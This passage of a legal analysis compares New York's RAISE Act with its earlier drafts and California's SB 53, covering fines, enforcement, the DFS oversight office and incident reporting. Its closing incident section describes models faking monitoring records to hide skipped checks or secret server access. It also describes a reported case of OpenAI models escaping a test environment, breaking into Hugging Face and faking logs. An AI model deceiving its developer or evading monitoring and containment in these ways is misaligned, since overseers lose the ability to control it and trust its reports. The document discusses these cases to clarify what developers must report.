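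Under the June 2025 bill, any violation of the section on developers' duties could lead to a fine, including a breach of the deployment ban. The final law instead lists four grounds:

- failing to publish or transmit a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report an incident as required;
- failing to comply with the company's own safety framework.

Some duties are not on this list. For example, a company breaks the law if it destroys the unredacted version of a published document before the required five years are up, but none of the four grounds clearly covers this violation.

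The rule on false statements became broader in some respects. The June bill prohibited knowingly false or misleading statements and omissions in or about the documents it required. The final law covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, wherever the statement appears. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false, but the developer can still rely on the good-faith exemption.

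The version of the bill voted on in June omitted two provisions against evasion that were in the March version. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and this would frustrate the recovery of penalties. The final law counts affiliates' revenue toward whether a developer qualifies as large, but has no similar rule on who must pay penalties.

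The March bill had no clause excluding private lawsuits, and it let employees harmed by a violation of its whistleblower provisions ask a court for an injunction. The June bill excluded private lawsuits under the act, and the final law does too. Someone injured by an AI model can still sue under other laws, because the final law leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

### Counting violations

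The final law does not define what counts as a separate violation. If a company files an incident report 30 days late, the Attorney General could argue that each day was a new violation. The text points to a single violation, however, because the company failed to report one incident. Elsewhere in the law, the Legislature set a fine of $1,000 "for each day" that a company fails to file its disclosure statement, but it did not use those words for incident reports.

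New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship with the user, also sets penalties by the day. The Attorney General may seek up to $15,000 a day for violations of its safety measures, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. At that rate, a fine would pass the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum on the 67th day. The RAISE Act's maximum probably doesn't rise if a company that has already missed the deadline waits another month, but a court must consider the severity of the violation and could treat a long delay as more severe.

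One incident can also involve several violations. A company might fail to report it, skip a step it had promised in its framework, and then publish a misleading statement about the danger. If the last two count as "subsequent" violations, the maximum penalty is $7 million: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. If "subsequent" means after a court has found a first violation, each is capped at $1 million, for a total of $3 million. Under the June bill, the same two readings give $70 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps every violation at $1 million, so the total would be $3 million.

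Morrison Foerster and IRMI describe the penalties but don't discuss how to count violations. A court may have to decide how to count them in the first case that involves more than one violation.

### A duty without a fine for smaller developers

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty section applies only when "a large frontier developer" fails to do so. A developer with $400 million in revenue is too small to count as large. If it hid a death caused by losing control of its model, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under the RAISE Act.

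The gap between who must report and who can be fined came from California's *SB 53*, which requires all frontier developers to report incidents but limits penalties to large ones. New York's June bill applied both the reporting duty and the fines to large developers, so it had no such gap.

Legal commentary has mostly overlooked the difference. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, which could lead a small company to think it could be fined. EconoTimes correctly notes that all frontier developers must report but that the Attorney General's lawsuits are against large ones.

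A fast-growing company can remain in the gap after it is no longer small, because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 will not count as large until January 2028.

The Legislature could have set a lower maximum fine for smaller developers instead of exempting them. Clark had warned that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies, which is a reason to spare them, but the law already tells courts to consider severity. Smaller developers' incidents are also not necessarily less dangerous, since their models have passed the same computing threshold.

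### Whether a court could still order compliance

The June bill let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning a court order to do something or stop doing it, or a ruling on what the law requires. She could have asked a court to stop a company from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The final law's penalty section mentions only a civil action to recover a fine.

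Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, lists injunctive or declaratory relief under section 1427 of the Assembly's amendment bill, A9449, but the text of S8828, the version both houses passed, does not contain it. Gluck may have carried the clause over from the June 2025 bill.

An injunction can matter more than a fine because disobeying a court order has its own consequences. *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) describes a Syracuse landlord who ignored an order to fix dangerous lead conditions in his rental properties. James's office filed a contempt motion, and he must now sell the properties and is permanently barred from owning rental units in New York.

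Attorney General Letitia James can also use other laws. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets her ask a court to stop a business that engages in "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" (1976 decision, Leagle). *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12)* (Allen and Vacco, 2024) describes it as an obscure 1956 statute that drew wide attention when James used it against Donald Trump. She has also used it against nursing homes and debt relief companies.

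The Attorney General could probably still obtain an injunction against a company that repeatedly violated the RAISE Act, though a single late report would be a harder case. The Act states that it does not "limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and failing to report an incident is illegal whether or not the Act attaches a fine to it. A developer could object that the Legislature must have meant something by removing the Act's injunction clause. It could also point out that another article of the General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate, expressly treats repeated violations as grounds for a case under section 63(12), while the RAISE Act has no such provision.

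Section 63(12) applies to "any person", so it may also partly close the gap for smaller developers. If one of them repeatedly failed to report incidents, a court could order it to comply.

Her other option is the state's consumer protection law, section 349 of the General Business Law, which would fit a misleading safety claim better than a late report. The law lets her seek injunctions, restitution and civil penalties, according to Venable's *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation* (2025), and recent changes loosened the requirement that the conduct be aimed at consumers. According to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices*, she must usually give ten calendar days' notice before suing, but can skip it if she needs urgent relief and finds that giving notice would not be in the public interest.

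Even a successful injunction would achieve less than it could have under the June bill. A court could order a company to file an overdue report or follow its own framework. But because the deployment ban no longer exists, a court could keep a model off the market under the RAISE Act only if the company had promised in its framework to hold such a model back, or had not met the law's registration requirements.

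### Whether the fines are large enough to matter

The sponsors wanted to remove any incentive to cut corners, but the final maximum fines are too low to do that on their own. If releasing a model two months early is worth $500 million to a company, a $1 million fine for skipping a promised test is a minor expense. The June maximum of $10 million would also have been small compared with that gain. The March formula would have come closer to removing the incentive, at least for companies with billions of dollars in computing costs.

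Some lawyers take the amounts more seriously. Davis Wright Tremaine calls New York's penalties "significant", and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million "a high ceiling" likely to encourage companies to comply. Neither compares the penalties with the companies' revenue.

The fines are better suited to the reporting duty than to decisions about releasing models. Writing a report costs almost nothing, and the report is exempt from public records requests. If a company conceals an incident and the Attorney General finds out, it faces a public lawsuit, an investigation that may uncover other violations, and questions from customers about what else it has hidden. For a company that sells its models to banks and hospitals, the publicity could easily cost more than the fine. Any false statements the company makes to hide the incident can also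 be further violations.

This argument depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that anyone will discover a concealed incident, a $1 million maximum means an expected fine of at most $100,000. The expected harm from bad publicity shrinks in the same way. Reporting is also risky, because the report could lead the Attorney General to a breach of the company's framework. A company that has ignored its framework may therefore decide to hide an incident, while one that has followed it has little to gain from doing so.

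By contrast, *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objected to the significant authority the original bill gave the state's executive agencies. The final law partly addresses this concern by removing the deployment ban and listing the grounds for a fine. The Attorney General still decides which cases to bring, and enforcement will depend heavily on the staff she has for them.

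### The Attorney General's AI unit

James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, 2026, six weeks before the law takes effect. In her summary of that week, she wrote that the unit belongs to her office's Economic Justice Division, will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology and will share its expertise with other parts of the office.

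The attorney general's new AI unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Its head is Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes reported that the unit was hiring when it was announced.

StateScoop reports that, besides its work on frontier models, the unit will help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children and on intimate images made with AI. Those laws are likely to produce more complaints than the RAISE Act, because users and parents can see the harm for themselves, while only a company's employees would see an unreported incident inside it.

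In September, Attorney General James's office urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through its whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The RAISE Act does not protect workers who make such reports, but California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who tell a federal authority or California's Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public. SB 53 does not list New York's Attorney General among the officials they may tell.

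## The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

Under the June 2025 bill, which created no regulator, developers would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. According to PYMNTS, they would also have submitted their safety protocols to both. Under the final law, developers send incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead. In her approval memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul wrote that the office would "help facilitate transparency and safety".

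The New York State Senate's text of the law refers only to "an office within the Department of Financial Services" and does not use the name DIGIT. The office reports to the superintendent, who heads the department. Hochul announced the name in her January 2026 State of the State address, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). Her plan went well beyond frontier models. The law firm Ogletree Deakins described an office that would coordinate online safety and technology governance across the state, alongside recent laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. The firm added that the announcement gave no details of the office's structure or authority. The chapter amendment supplied those details, but only for the RAISE Act.

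In her February budget testimony, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, acting DFS superintendent Asrow (2026) called DIGIT "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". Under the final law, however, the office is part of DFS and answers to the superintendent. If DIGIT's staff and the superintendent disagreed about whether to pass on a report, the superintendent would presumably decide.

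### What DIGIT must do and what it may do

| Subject | DIGIT must | DIGIT may |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' incident reports | Set up a way to file them, and review them | Send them to other government bodies |
| The public's incident reports | Set up a way to file them | Review them |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Set up a confidential way to submit them, and restrict access | Agree to a schedule other than every three months |
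| The Attorney General | Consider sending her reports and summaries | Send them |
| Regulations | | Adopt rules, and consider further reporting requirements |
| Federal reporting standards | Withdraw a designation that no longer meets the law's conditions | Designate a standard that developers can follow instead |
| Annual report | Produce one, beginning January 1, 2028 | Recommend changes to the law |
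| Registration | Publish a list of the developers that have filed | Impose fines after notice and a hearing |

DIGIT must review the reports, but the law doesn't define "review" or set a deadline for it, and DIGIT does not have to investigate an incident, reply to the developer or reach a conclusion. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes state AI laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence companies must keep. New York's act doesn't expressly require developers to preserve a model's activity logs after an incident, so if DIGIT later had questions about a model that deceived its developer, the best evidence might no longer exist.

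DIGIT has wide discretion to share incident reports and quarterly summaries with "other governmental entities". The law lists suggested factors to weigh, such as the severity of the incident, any continuing danger and the need to coordinate with others. DIGIT could send the state health department a report about a model that helped someone make a pathogen, or send a federal agency a report about a cyberattack, but it does not have to do either.

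DIGIT has the same discretion over sharing reports with the Attorney General, who would have received every report under the June 2025 bill. It must consider sending her reports "as appropriate", but the final law does not require it to share them, even if she asks. Without DIGIT's files, she may not know which incidents a company has reported. The law allows a standing agreement to forward every report, which would solve this problem.

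DIGIT can write rules to implement the act "as needed". It also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines they would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending safety frameworks to the office. Requiring large developers to send their frameworks would restore something close to a duty in the June 2025 bill, since the final law only requires them to publish the frameworks on their websites.

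The better reading of "consider" is that it allows DIGIT to impose new requirements, because the sentence is in the section on rulemaking authority and DIGIT would not need the Legislature's permission just to study them. But "consider" is an odd verb for a regulatory power, and a company could argue that it only allows DIGIT to study new requirements and recommend them to the Legislature.

If that reading is correct, DIGIT might be able to fill part of the gap left by the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. For example, it could try to create a separate duty to report the theft of model weights even if nobody has been hurt, though it could not call the theft a critical safety incident, because the Legislature has defined that term. Developers would probably object that the Legislature chose to require injury and that an office cannot undo this choice by regulation. A rule requiring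 a fuller second report on an incident already covered would be much easier to defend in court, because the law names post-incident information as an example.

DIGIT can designate a federal reporting standard, and California and Illinois have similar powers, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If the federal government later weakened a designated standard so that it no longer met the RAISE Act's conditions, DIGIT would have to withdraw the designation.

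The annual report must contain anonymized information about the incidents DIGIT has reviewed, developments relevant to the act, anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law that it recommends. DIGIT sends the report to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both houses, and the senior members of two legislative committees. DIGIT may publish it but doesn't have to. A member of the public could probably obtain a copy under the Freedom of Information Law, because the act's exemption covers incident reports and risk assessments but does not mention the annual report.

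### What DIGIT lacks

DIGIT cannot block a model's release on safety grounds. The June 2025 bill gave no agency that power either, but it contained the deployment ban, which the Attorney General could have enforced in court.

The act also gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a developer's records, interview its employees, test an unreleased model or order it to correct a fault. DFS examines banks and virtual currency companies, but the act does not extend those examinations to AI developers. DIGIT cannot fine a company for hiding an incident, as that is a matter for the Attorney General. If a report leaves out something important, DIGIT can ask the company about it. The company must name a contact to receive such questions, but the act doesn't expressly require anyone to answer them.

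A bill that Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October would add several of the missing powers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that DIGIT could limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Companies would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. The bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on developing frontier models over three years, including well-funded ones with no product on sale.

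Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners were among the bill's most important provisions. He wanted people with the same technical background as the companies' researchers to check the companies' claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". He noted that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. The current law gives DIGIT no right to even that much access.

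### Registration

The act requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with DIGIT. The developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. Although this requirement resembles a license, the law gives DIGIT no grounds to reject a complete and truthful statement, however dangerous the company's models are.

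A disclosure statement must include:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
- its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three contacts, ranked first to third, with the first responsible for inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies.

The ownership rules are much stricter for private companies. A private developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so at any time in the previous five years. A developer that is publicly traded, or has a publicly traded parent, must list only owners of 50% or more. A venture capital fund with 6% of a private laboratory would therefore appear in the statement, and remain there for years after selling its stake, while an investor with 40% of a publicly traded company would not appear. The difference is partly reasonable, because publicly traded companies already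 disclose their large shareholders under securities law.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially. DIGIT's published list will name the companies that have filed but must leave out their contacts. The law doesn't specify whether the public will see the ownership information. Even a list of names would be useful, since outsiders now have to guess which companies count as large frontier developers.

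DFS will divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify the basis for the division. If the cost were $4 million a year and eight companies had to pay, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, a company with 1% of the group's combined revenue would pay $40,000. Smaller developers pay nothing, although DIGIT must review their incident reports too. The shares can cover only the cost of administering this act, so DIGIT needs other money for its work on social media or chatbots.

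Because the industry pays for DIGIT's work on frontier models, that work does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax revenue. This funding could also make the office dependent on the companies it oversees, but the risk seems small because payment is compulsory and the department sets the amount.

A developer that fails to file, or does not correct false information in its statement, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1,000 about every minute, and a full year of fines would total $365,000. If a developer does not pay its share of the assessments, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This might mean the debt itself or a penalty of the same size on top of it, so a company that skipped a $500,000 share could owe either $500,000 or $1 million.

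The daily fine is probably not the only penalty available. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to transmit a document that the act requires, and a disclosure statement appears to be such a document. DIGIT's fines are in addition to other penalties. The section on fines mistakenly refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. A court would most likely take it to mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

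Registration is due by January 1, 2027, and the revenue test on that date uses revenue from 2026, which ends only the day before. Most of the companies concerned are far enough above $500 million to know already that they must register. A company close to the threshold would have to estimate its revenue, because the act gives no grace period for finalizing its accounts.

### Why a financial regulator

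DFS has done work close to what the RAISE Act requires, though it may seem a strange place to send a report about a model that has escaped its developer's control. It ordinarily works with banks, insurers and lenders, and most of Asrow's testimony concerned the cost of insurance and other financial services.

The nearest precedent is DFS's cybersecurity regulation, which Asrow called the first of its kind in the nation. Companies under the regulation must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred. Bores cited the financial industry's deadline when he defended the one in his bill. Companies must also update DFS when they learn something new and give it any information it requests about the incident. The RAISE Act imposes neither of these duties, but DIGIT could use the regulation as a model if it decides to require information after an incident. DFS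 finished phasing in amendments to the regulation in November 2025.

DFS has also built up oversight of a new technology before. Asrow ran its supervision of virtual currency companies before she became acting superintendent. She told legislators that under her leadership the department tripled the size of its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She described New York's system as widely regarded as the strongest in the world, though she was assessing her own work. The figures show that DFS can expand a small technical team, but it achieved those results through licensing and supervision, powers that DIGIT does not have over AI developers.

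DFS has narrower experience with AI itself. In 2024 it issued guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, on customer service at virtual currency companies and on cybersecurity risks. At the end of 2025 it adopted its first policy on its own staff's use of AI. All of this concerns how organizations use AI tools. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may have to judge whether a model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a bank examiner's training is little help with that. A financial regulator is well prepared for the rest of the work, such as running a portal, checking deadlines, protecting confidential files and billing companies.

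In California, according to the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026), the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and the Department of Technology is responsible for annual updates to definitions. New York makes one office responsible for both the reports and any recommended changes to the law. The law firm Jones Walker singled out this office in DFS as a distinguishing feature of New York's act.

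An emergency agency is better placed to act on a report while people are still in danger, because it coordinates disaster response, whereas DFS would have to pass the report to someone else. The 24-hour rule partly offsets this disadvantage. But most reports will probably arrive after the immediate danger is over, when the main task will be to find out what went wrong and whether other companies have the same weakness. An office that registers the companies and reads their risk summaries every three months should be better at that, provided it has the technical staff.

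### How far the office has got

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. Spangler reports that he will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California company that works on AI security. His background suits the administrative side of the job, but DIGIT will also need engineers and AI researchers to question a developer's account of an incident.

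DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes. The duty to register starts with the rest of the act on January 1 and applies only to large developers. Some earlier news reports, including WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), gave the impression that developers had to register in November.

As of early December 2026, the state did not appear to have announced a director, DIGIT's staffing or budget, a form for incident reports, proposed regulations or a list of registered companies. The list is not required yet. The form is more urgent, because a developer could have to report an incident in the first days of January. Without a form, the developer could still meet the deadline by sending DIGIT the four required items in writing, but only if it knew where to send them. Unless DIGIT issues rules by the end of the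 year, companies will also start 2027 without official answers on when the 72 hours begin and how DFS will divide its costs.

The state is also trying to build technical expertise in another institution. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will independently test advanced AI systems, conduct safety research and train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). It has a $30 million donation from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and others. The center could advise DIGIT on difficult reports and train people DIGIT might later hire. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center access to their models, so the center may have to rely on models that are already public or on companies' cooperation.

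### Sharing reports with other states

In September 2026 Narayan argued in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, that New York could share its AI safety reports with other states without new legislation, through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. A developer might report an incident to New York on the third day and to California on the fifteenth. If DIGIT forwarded the report at once, California's officials could have it 12 days sooner. The two states could also compare their files and ask the developer why an incident appeared in only one of them. States without a reporting law would gain the most, because they would otherwise receive no reports.

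New York's law allows the first step because it does not limit the "other governmental entities" to agencies in New York. DIGIT is supposed to use its discretion under the law, so automatically sharing every report would be easier to challenge than deciding on each one or following a written policy that applied the law's factors.

The reports are harder to keep confidential after they leave New York, because New York's exemption does not bind other states. California exempts incident reports that developers file under SB 53, but it is unclear whether that exemption would cover a copy of a report filed in New York. A state with no AI law may have no specific exemption.

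Some financial platforms have their own legal protection, so using one could help. One candidate is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which state regulators first used for mortgage companies. According to a guest on *RegFi Episode 64*, a podcast from the law firm Orrick, it now covers debt collectors, credit reporting bureaus, money transmitters and others, and helps states share information. The federal statute behind it, *12 U.S.C. § 5111*, overrides state open records laws that give the system's protected information less confidentiality than the statute does. If that protection applied to AI incident reports, it would solve the problem of other states' public records laws.

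The confidentiality protections probably would not follow a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, because lawmakers wrote them for financial licensing. In Justia's *2022 New York Laws* (2022), the corresponding section of New York's banking law covers information that mortgage loan originators provide to the superintendent. A Maryland law on Counsel Stack lets officials share information from the licensing system without losing its confidentiality, but only with regulators who oversee the money transmission industry. The California office does not regulate money transmitters or mortgage lenders, so a report might be protected in the system but lose that protection when it reached the officials who needed it.

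The quarterly summaries would be riskier to share than the incident reports. New York's exemption for documents sent to other agencies covers "any report transmitted", but the sentences before it refer to "reports or summaries". A person requesting a summary could therefore argue that the Legislature deliberately left summaries out of the exemption. DIGIT must also ensure that only authorized personnel can access reports on internal use, which would be difficult on a platform with users in many states unless the platform could set permissions for each document.

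Some states might have to pass their own exemption before DIGIT could safely send them full reports. Until then, DIGIT could send them a short warning that described the type of failure without naming the developer. The warning would contain little that a company could call a trade secret, and those states would still learn what to look for.

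## The same incidents tested under each version

New York kept the 72-hour deadline that the Legislature passed in June 2025, but the deadline applies only to events that a company has to report. Four incidents, three of them invented, show which events each version covers. In each incident, the developer is large enough to be covered by every version, and its models meet all the thresholds and operate partly in New York. Each version is treated as if it had been in force at the time.

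The June 2025 bill requires reports to the Attorney General and the homeland security division within 72 hours. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but sends reports to DIGIT instead. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

### Stolen weights, nobody hurt

At 09:00 on Monday, March 1, 2027, a developer confirms that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. As far as the company knows, nobody has used the copy to hurt anyone.

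The June bill lists theft of weights among its four kinds of event, so the developer must report this theft if it also provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A theft of weights usually would. A developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes them, and can also retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. If the developer's tests had found that the unfiltered model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer would have to report the theft by 09:00 on Thursday, March 4.

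The company could argue against reporting if the intruder took an encrypted copy without the key, or if the model was no more capable than models that anyone can download. It could also argue that a thief's later crimes were not reasonably foreseeable, because the bill attributed harm caused by another person to a developer only if that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable. That argument is weak, because the New York State Senate's print of the bill required developers to plan for unauthorized access and misuse "including by sophisticated actors".

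Under SB 53 and the final law, the company does not have to report the theft. Both cover stolen weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The theft does not fit the other three kinds of critical safety incident either, unless the model itself helped to copy the weights and hid this from the company.

The developer could still have to report the theft later. If someone used the stolen copy in June to make a poison and one person fell ill, the theft would become a critical safety incident. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough facts to believe this had happened, but it cannot see what thieves do with a copy and might never connect the illness to its model. DIGIT might then never hear of the theft, because the quarterly summaries cover risk from the company's internal use of its models and would not include it.

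### Deception during ordinary internal use

In the second incident, a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to maintain the company's software. On March 1 they discover that the model has altered the records the company's monitoring system reads. They were not testing the model, so the exclusion for evaluations does not apply.

The answer depends on what the model was hiding. In a mild case, it skipped some checks on new code and changed the records to show that the code had passed. In a serious case, it obtained passwords to servers the company had put off limits and changed the records to hide that it was using them.

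Both versions of the incident involve deceiving the developer to get around monitoring. The final law, as published by the New York State Senate, also requires the deception to occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The serious version probably meets this condition if the model is also good at hacking. Evading the developer's control is one of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists, and a model with secret access to important servers is closer to being able to cause $1 billion in damage. The mild version probably does not, because although the model has shown that it will falsify records, faking code checks is far from causing 50 deaths.

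The word "increased" is hard to apply because the law gives no baseline. If the model had been falsifying records for months before the engineers found out, a company could argue that the discovery did not increase the risk, since the model was just as dangerous the day before. The alternative is to compare the risk with what the company previously had reason to believe, so that an unwelcome discovery counts as an increase. This reading fits the word "demonstrates" better, since a demonstration changes what people know, and it fits the Legislature's wish to hear about emerging risks.

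"Materially" is no easier to interpret. Suppose a company's estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million. The risk is ten times higher but still very small, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the increase is material. No company can estimate the risk that precisely, so its own staff will have to judge whether an increase is material.

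The company must also decide whether the model altered the records "to subvert" its monitoring or because of a fault. The model's explanation of its behavior may be poor evidence. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to the RAISE Act from a Cornell University research lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, gives models incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators. They add that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this problem.

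The June bill's test did not depend on purpose. The altered records would count as behavior that no user had requested, and perhaps as a critical failure of the company's controls. The company would then have to report the incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, however slightly. The serious version would clearly qualify. The mild version might also qualify, because a monitoring system that a model can fool about code checks may also miss something worse.

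The results under SB 53 are the same as under the final law, except for the deadline. If the engineers' finding on March 1 counts as discovery, the report is due on March 16 in California and March 4 in New York.

### A chemical attack that kills 60 people

On March 1 a man releases a toxic chemical in a train station and kills 60 people. Three weeks later the police find that he used a frontier model, and they contact its developer. By noon on Wednesday, March 24, the developer has confirmed from its logs that the model corrected his mistakes and gave him advice he would otherwise have needed from a chemist.

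This is a critical safety incident under SB 53 and the final law, because more than 50 people died and the model contributed materially. New York's 72-hour deadline falls at noon on Saturday, March 27, and California's 15-day deadline falls on April 8. If the attacker has accomplices who still hold some of the chemical, both laws also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering the danger.

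In addition to the death toll, the law requires the model to have provided "expert-level assistance", and it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. If the man had only asked for facts printed in any chemistry textbook, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument would be harder to make if the model had helped him with his particular mistakes.

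The June bill's threshold of 100 counted serious injuries as well as deaths, so an attack that killed 60 people would have been reportable as critical harm if it also seriously injured 40. That many injuries are quite likely, because chemical attacks often injure far more people than they kill. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people and injured more than a thousand.

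The June bill would almost certainly have required a report even if fewer people had been injured. The man's use of the model was presumably unauthorized, since developers' terms of service forbid making weapons, and the filters meant to stop him had failed. An attack that killed 60 people with a model's help is also strong evidence that another could kill 100.

The authorities would know about the attack without a report, as Arnold and Llerena pointed out about disasters of this size, but they might not know about the model. If the company had found the conversations before the police searched the man's computer, they could have found out from its report how he had learned to make the chemical and whether other users had asked for the same help.

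### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

The fourth incident is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the company's systems to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research prototype it never intended to release. The models also gained access to four accounts on four other services. OpenAI did not report any injuries.

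The June bill would probably have required a report. OpenAI had asked its models to hack within a test, but as KQED put it, "They were not told to leave the building". The models therefore left the test environment without a user requesting it, and the technical control meant to isolate that environment failed. The bill did not exclude evaluations. OpenAI's own account is also evidence of increased risk, since the company concluded that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings" and called the event an unprecedented cyber incident.

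The date of that report is less certain. According to KQED, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. But under the June bill, the escape might have been a safety incident before the models reached Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that its security team had found the anomalous activity internally, and Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The Attorney General could have argued that the 72 hours began when OpenAI's staff knew enough about the escape, well before the company's public statement on July 21.

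Under SB 53 and the final law, only the deception category could apply, and it leaves three questions.

One question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. The company's July account describes a break-in but does not mention deception of OpenAI. The later investigation by METR and Redwood Research found faked activity logs, which could well qualify if the models faked them to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. The logs could also affect the deadline, because the final law's 72 hours would not start until the company knew enough about them to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

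Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" as covering only those designed to elicit deception, a reading the text supports. On that reading, OpenAI's hacking test falls outside the exclusion. The company could answer that a hacking test invites models to defeat security controls, and that the models were still trying to solve the test when they left. But OpenAI's own safeguards were not among the targets the test gave them.

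KQED describes an earlier test that comes closer to fitting the exclusion. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed system and then contact the researcher. The model succeeded and also found a route to the open internet, which the researcher had not asked for. If it had deceived Anthropic to escape as asked, there would have been a good case for applying the exclusion. It is less clear that the exclusion would cover deception used to reach the open internet.

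The hardest question, which the public facts do not settle, is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. This was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the law lists as one way a catastrophe can happen. But it is unclear how much closer it brought anyone to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which suggests that they had no wider aim. Still, models that will break into a company for a test score might do serious damage if the score depended on a hospital or a power grid.

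California's officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, but DIGIT can interpret the same words for itself and could reach a different conclusion about a similar event in 2027.

### What the four incidents show

| Incident | June 2025 bill: Attorney General and homeland security division, 72 hours | SB 53: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Final law: DIGIT, 72 hours | Deciding point in SB 53 and the final law |
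|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception to hide secret access | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deception to hide skipped checks | Arguable | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
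| Chemical attack that kills 60 | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | More than 50 casualties; expert-level assistance |
| Escape from OpenAI's test | Probably reportable | Open, though officials said no | Open | Deception; purpose of the evaluation; materially increased catastrophic risk |

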